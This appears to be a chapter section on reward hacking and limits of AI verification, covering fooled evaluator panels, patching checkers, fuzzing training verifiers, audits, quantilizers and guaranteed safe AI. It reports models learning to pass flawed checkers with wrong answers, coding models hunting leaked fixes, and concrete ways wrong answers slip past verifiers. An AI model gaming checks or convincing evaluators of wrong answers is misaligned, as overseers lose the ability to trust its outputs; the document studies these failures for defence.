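In Wen and colleagues' disputed question-answering experiment, evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41 to 65 per cent after the model was trained. If three evaluators had judged each answer independently, and every wrong answer had been equally hard to spot, a majority vote would have accepted 37 per cent of the wrong answers before training, slightly fewer than a single evaluator. After training it would have accepted 72 per cent, more than a single evaluator, because voting helps only when each voter is right more often than not. Requiring all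 three to approve would still have stopped most of the wrong answers, but the share accepted would have risen from 7 to 28 per cent.

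## Repairing the checker and limiting the search

Although a more varied panel of human raters is harder to fool, a fixed checker is easier to correct, because engineers can find and fix errors that recur.

### One fault, one fix

Suppose a robot brushes past a crouching worker in the warehouse, and the worker reports it. The engineers run the same route and camera data through the checker, which accepts the route again. They step through the calculation and find where the worker disappears from the floor map. They extend the model to represent crouching people and send the update to every warehouse that runs the software. If the company kept the old routes and camera data, the engineers can also recheck every past approval and list the other times a robot came too close to someone crouching.

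Little of this works for a dispatcher who looked away for a moment. The dispatcher will probably reject the same route if shown it again, so there is no fault to locate. To recheck past approvals, people have to judge them all again. Mistakes that dispatchers share are somewhat easier to fix. The company can move a badly placed camera once, but it has to correct a misconception in each person separately.

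Repair can start only after someone notices a bad approval. If people notice one in twenty, a gap in the checker produces twenty bad approvals on average before anyone starts work on it. If the planner uses the gap heavily, people notice it sooner, but the average number of bad approvals stays the same. Twenty near misses in a warehouse may be tolerable, but repairing the checker afterwards is worth little where a single failure would be a catastrophe.

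Fixing the checker also doesn't undo what a model learned by training against the old one. Gui's coding models searched for leaked fixes in projects that contained none, perhaps because they had learned to do so in earlier training.

### The next gap

The usual objection is that a strong planner will move to another gap. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a planner that ranks some option X highest, and developers who add a penalty P to exclude everything like X. The planner may next choose X′, the option most similar to X that doesn't trigger P. In the warehouse, X is the route past crouching workers. Once the engineers patch that, the fastest accepted route might run past someone standing half behind a pallet, whom the model also misses. Lyu and colleagues saw a version of this when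 they blocked one kind of empty answer and another replaced it.

Whether the patching ever ends depends partly on how many gaps the patches themselves create. Suppose a checker starts with *K* gaps, and each patch closes one but opens *b* new ones on average. If *b* is below 1, the expected total number of patches is

*K* / (1 − *b*)

With 20 gaps and *b* = 0.5, the expected number of patches is 40. If *b* is 1 or more, it is infinite. The formula also assumes that the world stays the same. A new type of trolley or a new way of stacking shelves can open a gap in the warehouse model even if nobody changes the software.

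Developers don't have to close every gap, though. A planner that always picks the highest-scoring accepted plan does no harm if that plan is correct. The safe detour takes 90 seconds, so a gap that admits only 100-second routes can stay open as long as the detour is available. When a task has no correct solution, every gap matters, because anything the checker accepts is wrong. Li and colleagues' comparison of two patches suggests first closing the gaps that can be exploited on the most tasks.

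Patching can also end with a proof that covers every case. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argues that a trusted proof checker is much harder to reward hack than a set of tests, because the AI has to prove its code correct for all inputs. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes how the Lean FRO, which develops the Lean language, used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found on almost every computer. The Lean FRO proved that compressing and then decompressing any file returns the original data, so no search will find a file for which the verified code fails to do this.

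But the theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller. A program that returns every file unchanged would satisfy it, so a planner with no other test to pass could submit that program.

### Fuzzing a verifier before training

Developers can look for gaps in a verifier before a planner exploits them. One way is fuzzing, which means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs to see where it fails. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* applies fuzzing to the verifiers that score answers in training. The method disguises wrong answers in various ways and runs each one through both the verifier and a stricter reference. Any answer that the verifier accepts and the reference rejects is a candidate exploit.

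The study began with verifiers containing common programming mistakes. A maths verifier accepted an answer if the right number came first in the text, even if a different final answer followed. It passed 83 per cent of the wrong answers that the fuzzer generated. A code verifier passed 56 per cent, including programs that merely printed the expected output. The table tracks a third verifier, for tool calls, which are short structured messages that a model sends to make another program do something, such as schedule a meeting. Each row includes the rules from the rows above it.

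| Rule | Wrong calls accepted |
|---|---|
| Required fields must be present | 87.4% |
| Tool name must be right | 74.8% |
| Values must be right | 37.4% |
| No extra fields | 24.8% |
| No duplicate fields | 12.4% |
| No text around the call | 0% |

When the verifiers had gaps, a simple search that saw only the rewards and drew on a fixed pool of answer templates found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 maths trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials, and within four queries in all of them. It found no exploits in the strict verifiers.

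Fuzzing can guide repairs, but the zero at the bottom of the table applies only to the cases the fuzzer generated, and the same researchers planted the bugs and chose the disguises. If neither the fuzzer nor the reference accounts for a defect, the two verifiers won't disagree about it. In the warehouse, a fuzzer that varied only the position and speed of standing people would never test a crouching one. Letting a planner choose the test cases, as Aguilar Martín did in Beacon, helps only if testers have a correct model to compare against. Helff and colleagues' renaming test needs no second verifier, but it catches only answers that depend on names.

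Stricter rules can also reject good work. The study tested two existing maths checkers on 60 wrong answers and 40 correct ones. The first, math-verify, accepted 10 of the wrong answers, all of which had the right number in the text but not in the required final-answer format. The second accepted none. Neither rejected a correct answer, but the second failed to parse 24 of the 100 answers, compared with 10 for the first, so it might reject correct answers written in other formats.

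### Correcting a world model from preferences

A world model needs a different kind of test, because its mistakes are wrong predictions about what happens next. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose using human judgement to correct the model. A person sees two sequences of events that the model has generated and chooses the more physically realistic one. The question has to be about realism, because someone asked which sequence was better might well choose an impossible one. In a maze, for example, a route that passes through a wall may reach the goal in three steps when a possible route takes seven.

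Let ℓ(σ) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a sequence σ, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps. The method treats the model as preferring σ₀ to σ₁ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ₁) − ℓ(σ₀)))

If the honest route has a log-probability of −5 and the route through the wall has −4, the predicted chance that a person chooses the honest route is 27 per cent. When a person does choose it, training adjusts the model to raise that figure, so the model assigns a lower probability to walking through walls.

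Each answer carries little information. A model learned from scratch needed about a million comparisons to match one learned from 1,000 observed transitions. RENEW therefore starts with an existing model. It trains several copies and asks mainly about situations where their predictions differ, because answers there should help most. The table shows the percentage of transitions predicted correctly in mazes of different sizes, before and after 1,600 comparisons.

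| Maze | Before | Questions spread evenly | Questions where copies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the model, but spreading the questions evenly made it worse. A repair can therefore damage parts of a model that were already correct.

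In these tests, a program that knew the true rules answered the questions in place of people, so the results don't show how well human judges would do. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also measured prediction errors but didn't test whether a planner could exploit the errors that remained.

The method would have particular trouble with the crouching worker. If every copy of the warehouse model predicts an empty aisle, the copies agree, so RENEW is unlikely to send that prediction to a person for review. Even if it did, the person could spot a visible error, such as a robot driving through a wall, but couldn't tell that the model had left a worker out of a realistic-looking aisle.

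### Why verdicts alone can't expose wrong answers

Developers can't, in general, find a verifier's mistakes using only the data they already have from training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this even for developers who keep all the prompts, answers and verdicts, as well as the model's parameters and gradients throughout training. The proof assumes that they have no other information about which answers are correct.

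Suppose a verifier accepts both 56 and 54 as the product of 7 and 8. Training would proceed in exactly the same way if both answers were correct, so any given training record is equally likely whether 54 is right or wrong. A monitor that uses only this record, without checking the arithmetic, must therefore raise an alarm equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

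Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't identify which ones. The record would look the same if 54 were right and 56 wrong, so for any accepted answer, every monitor has at least a 50 per cent chance of error under one of the possibilities. Likewise, no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing correct ones. An update that makes 54 rarer helps if 54 is wrong but does harm if it is right. This limit also applies to the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, because that penalty uses no information about correctness.

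In practice, developers know some arithmetic and can often recognize a fake system message, so the theorem doesn't leave them helpless. It does mean that this knowledge has to come from outside the verifier.

### What audits add

Moya and colleagues use audits to find out whether particular accepted answers are correct. Let *G* be the probability that the model gives a correct answer and *H* the probability that it gives a wrong one that passes. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the average reward is *G* + *H*, so different mixes of correct and wrong answers can produce the same average reward.

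Their correction starts with the change to the model that would most quickly lower the probability of the wrong answers that audits have found. It then removes the part of that change that would affect the total's growth, *G* + *H*, so lowering *H* raises *G* by the same amount.

They tested this on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint always passed. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on examples in which 30 per cent of the answers were correct and another 30 per cent were wrong but would pass the verifier.

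| Training | Correct on new prompts |
|---|---|
| Verifier only | 2.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |
| With audits of every accepted answer | 97.2% |

With the verifier alone, 99.4 per cent of answers passed, so the reward looked nearly perfect while almost every answer was wrong.

Auditing a quarter of the answers probably worked so well because there was one common trick. Rare exploits are harder to catch. If one accepted answer in 1,000 uses an exploit, auditing a quarter of 10,000 accepted answers will turn up 2.5 examples on average. Once the exploit has spread to a tenth of the answers, the same audit would turn up about 250. Audits therefore work best against exploits that are already spreading. That is useful in training, but detection may come too late for a plan with irreversible effects.

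The audit labels in the experiment were always right. Human auditors would make the shared errors that Wen and colleagues studied, and a panel of AI judges has shared errors too. If auditors approve a wrong answer because it sounds convincing, the audit won't correct the verifier's mistake. Still, auditors who make many mistakes can be valuable if their mistakes differ from the verifier's, because a wrong answer must then get past both. Having people audit the verifier may be a better use of varied human judgement than having them replace it.

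### Planning against several world models

Repairs take time, and some gaps will stay open, so developers may also want to limit what a planner can gain from them. They could, for example, check each plan against several world models. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI permits a set of models or a probability distribution over them. The strictest rule accepts a plan only if it meets the specification in every model.

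If five models each have a 10 per cent chance of missing some hazard, and their omissions are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if there is also a 2 per cent chance that the hazard is absent from the data behind all of them, that chance rises to slightly over 2 per cent, and adding a hundred more models built from the same data would hardly change it. The same arithmetic applies to raters who share a mistake.

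In the warehouse, requiring a route to be safe in several models doesn't protect a crouching worker if none of the models includes crouching workers. Learning a distribution over models from data has the same limit. More computing power can bring the distribution closer to what the data support, but it can't add a possibility that none of the candidate models can express.

### Quantilizers

Another option is to search less hard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there. The abstract gives the example of a system that would pursue its task of making money on the stock market regardless of whether it caused a crash. Taylor's alternative to such a maximizer is the quantilizer, which starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the routes that experienced drivers choose. It ranks the actions by score,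 keeps the top fraction *f*, and picks one of those at random, with chances proportional to their original probabilities.

A simple calculation limits the damage. Let *t*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution. The quantilizer gives zero probability to actions outside the top fraction and multiplies the others by 1/*f*, so no action's probability exceeds *t*(*a*)/*f*. If *h*(*a*) is the harm that an action causes, and harm is never negative, then

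expected harm ≤ (1/*f*) · Σ *t*(*a*) *h*(*a*)

The sum is the expected harm from the trusted distribution. The bound holds however badly the score misjudges the actions, but it is weaker when the trusted distribution is more harmful.

If *f* = 0.01 and one trusted action in a million falls into a gap, the quantilizer hits the gap with probability at most 0.01 per cent per decision, which gives at most one expected hit over ten thousand decisions. The table gives the worst case for other values of *f*, in which every action in the gap ranks in the top fraction. The last column also assumes independent decisions.

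| Fraction *f* | Expected hits in 10,000 decisions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.001 | 10 | over 99.9% |

A maximizer that found the same gap and scored it highest each time would exploit it in all ten thousand decisions. So the quantilizer can prevent thousands of failures, but in the worst case it is still more likely than not to fail at least once.

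The limit applies equally to good ideas. If one trusted action in a million solves a hard problem, a quantilizer with *f* = 0.01 finds the solution at most once in 10,000 tries. If wrong and correct answers both reach the top fraction, the quantilizer doesn't improve the ratio between them. People who want a planner for problems that no trusted source can solve will be tempted to lower *f*, which weakens the protection.

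The guarantee can also weaken over a sequence of decisions. If a disaster requires three particular choices in a row, and the system quantilizes each choice separately, the probability of all three can rise by a factor of (1/*f*)³, or a million when *f* is 0.01. Quantilizing whole plans limits the factor to 100, but it requires a trusted distribution over them. Showing that this distribution produces a plan in the gap no more than once in a million samples would take about three million samples without finding one.

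### The dispute over missing parts

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI have several replies to the worry that a world model will leave something out. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a model should include uncertainty about itself, so that a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee. They also argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if the world is predictable enough for that, it must be possible to model it accurately enough. Finally, they say that if nobody can model the world well enough to show that a system meets a specification, presumably no other method can ensure that it does.

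One proposal is to monitor the system while it runs and hand control to a trusted backup if events contradict the model's predictions, so that safety doesn't depend on the model alone. A robot that touches something in an aisle marked empty could stop at once. A self-driving car can't safely switch itself off in traffic, so it needs a backup that can bring it to a safe state. The system could also lose its authority to act after a fixed period unless it passes verification again.

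Critics reply that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has produced one for the behaviour of a complex machine in the physical world. Makers of cars and drones would already value such proofs highly, so the critics take their absence as evidence that the problem is hard. The dangers people worry about most seem harder still. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless could require a model of the human body and measurements of its condition that nobody can yet take. Even a perfect proof about a machine's design wouldn't establish that a buyer's machine matches that design. The critics accept that formal models can provide useful estimates, but object to calling these estimates guarantees.

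The critics have the stronger case about parts missing from the model. A planner needs to predict only the events its plan depends on, while a verifier has to cover every way the plan could hurt someone. The warehouse robots deliver crates reliably even though their model has never included a crouching worker. Stating uncertainty helps only with things the model can represent. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a real robotaxi that kept driving with a pedestrian trapped underneath it, a situation it had failed to model.

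The advocates' case is stronger for narrow properties, which require describing much less of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with examples such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

### Where ARIA's programme stands

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has moved in that direction. It now funds eight cybersecurity projects, worth £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme dropped a planned second round of work on physical systems. Ammann, who took over as director from Dalrymple, now technical adviser, reports that £18 million originally meant for training AI models went to verification tools instead. The programme should finish at the end of 2027.

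ARIA says it made the change because AI advanced faster than expected and disproved its assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. It doesn't attribute the change to missing parts in world models. Dalrymple had also come to expect that ordinary AI progress would soon provide many of the abilities the programme had planned to fund. The change is therefore weak evidence about whether a gatekeeper for the physical world could work. Ammann's plan still lists energy grids and medical devices as possible later applications, and it includes tools to compare incoming observations with the world model while a system runs.
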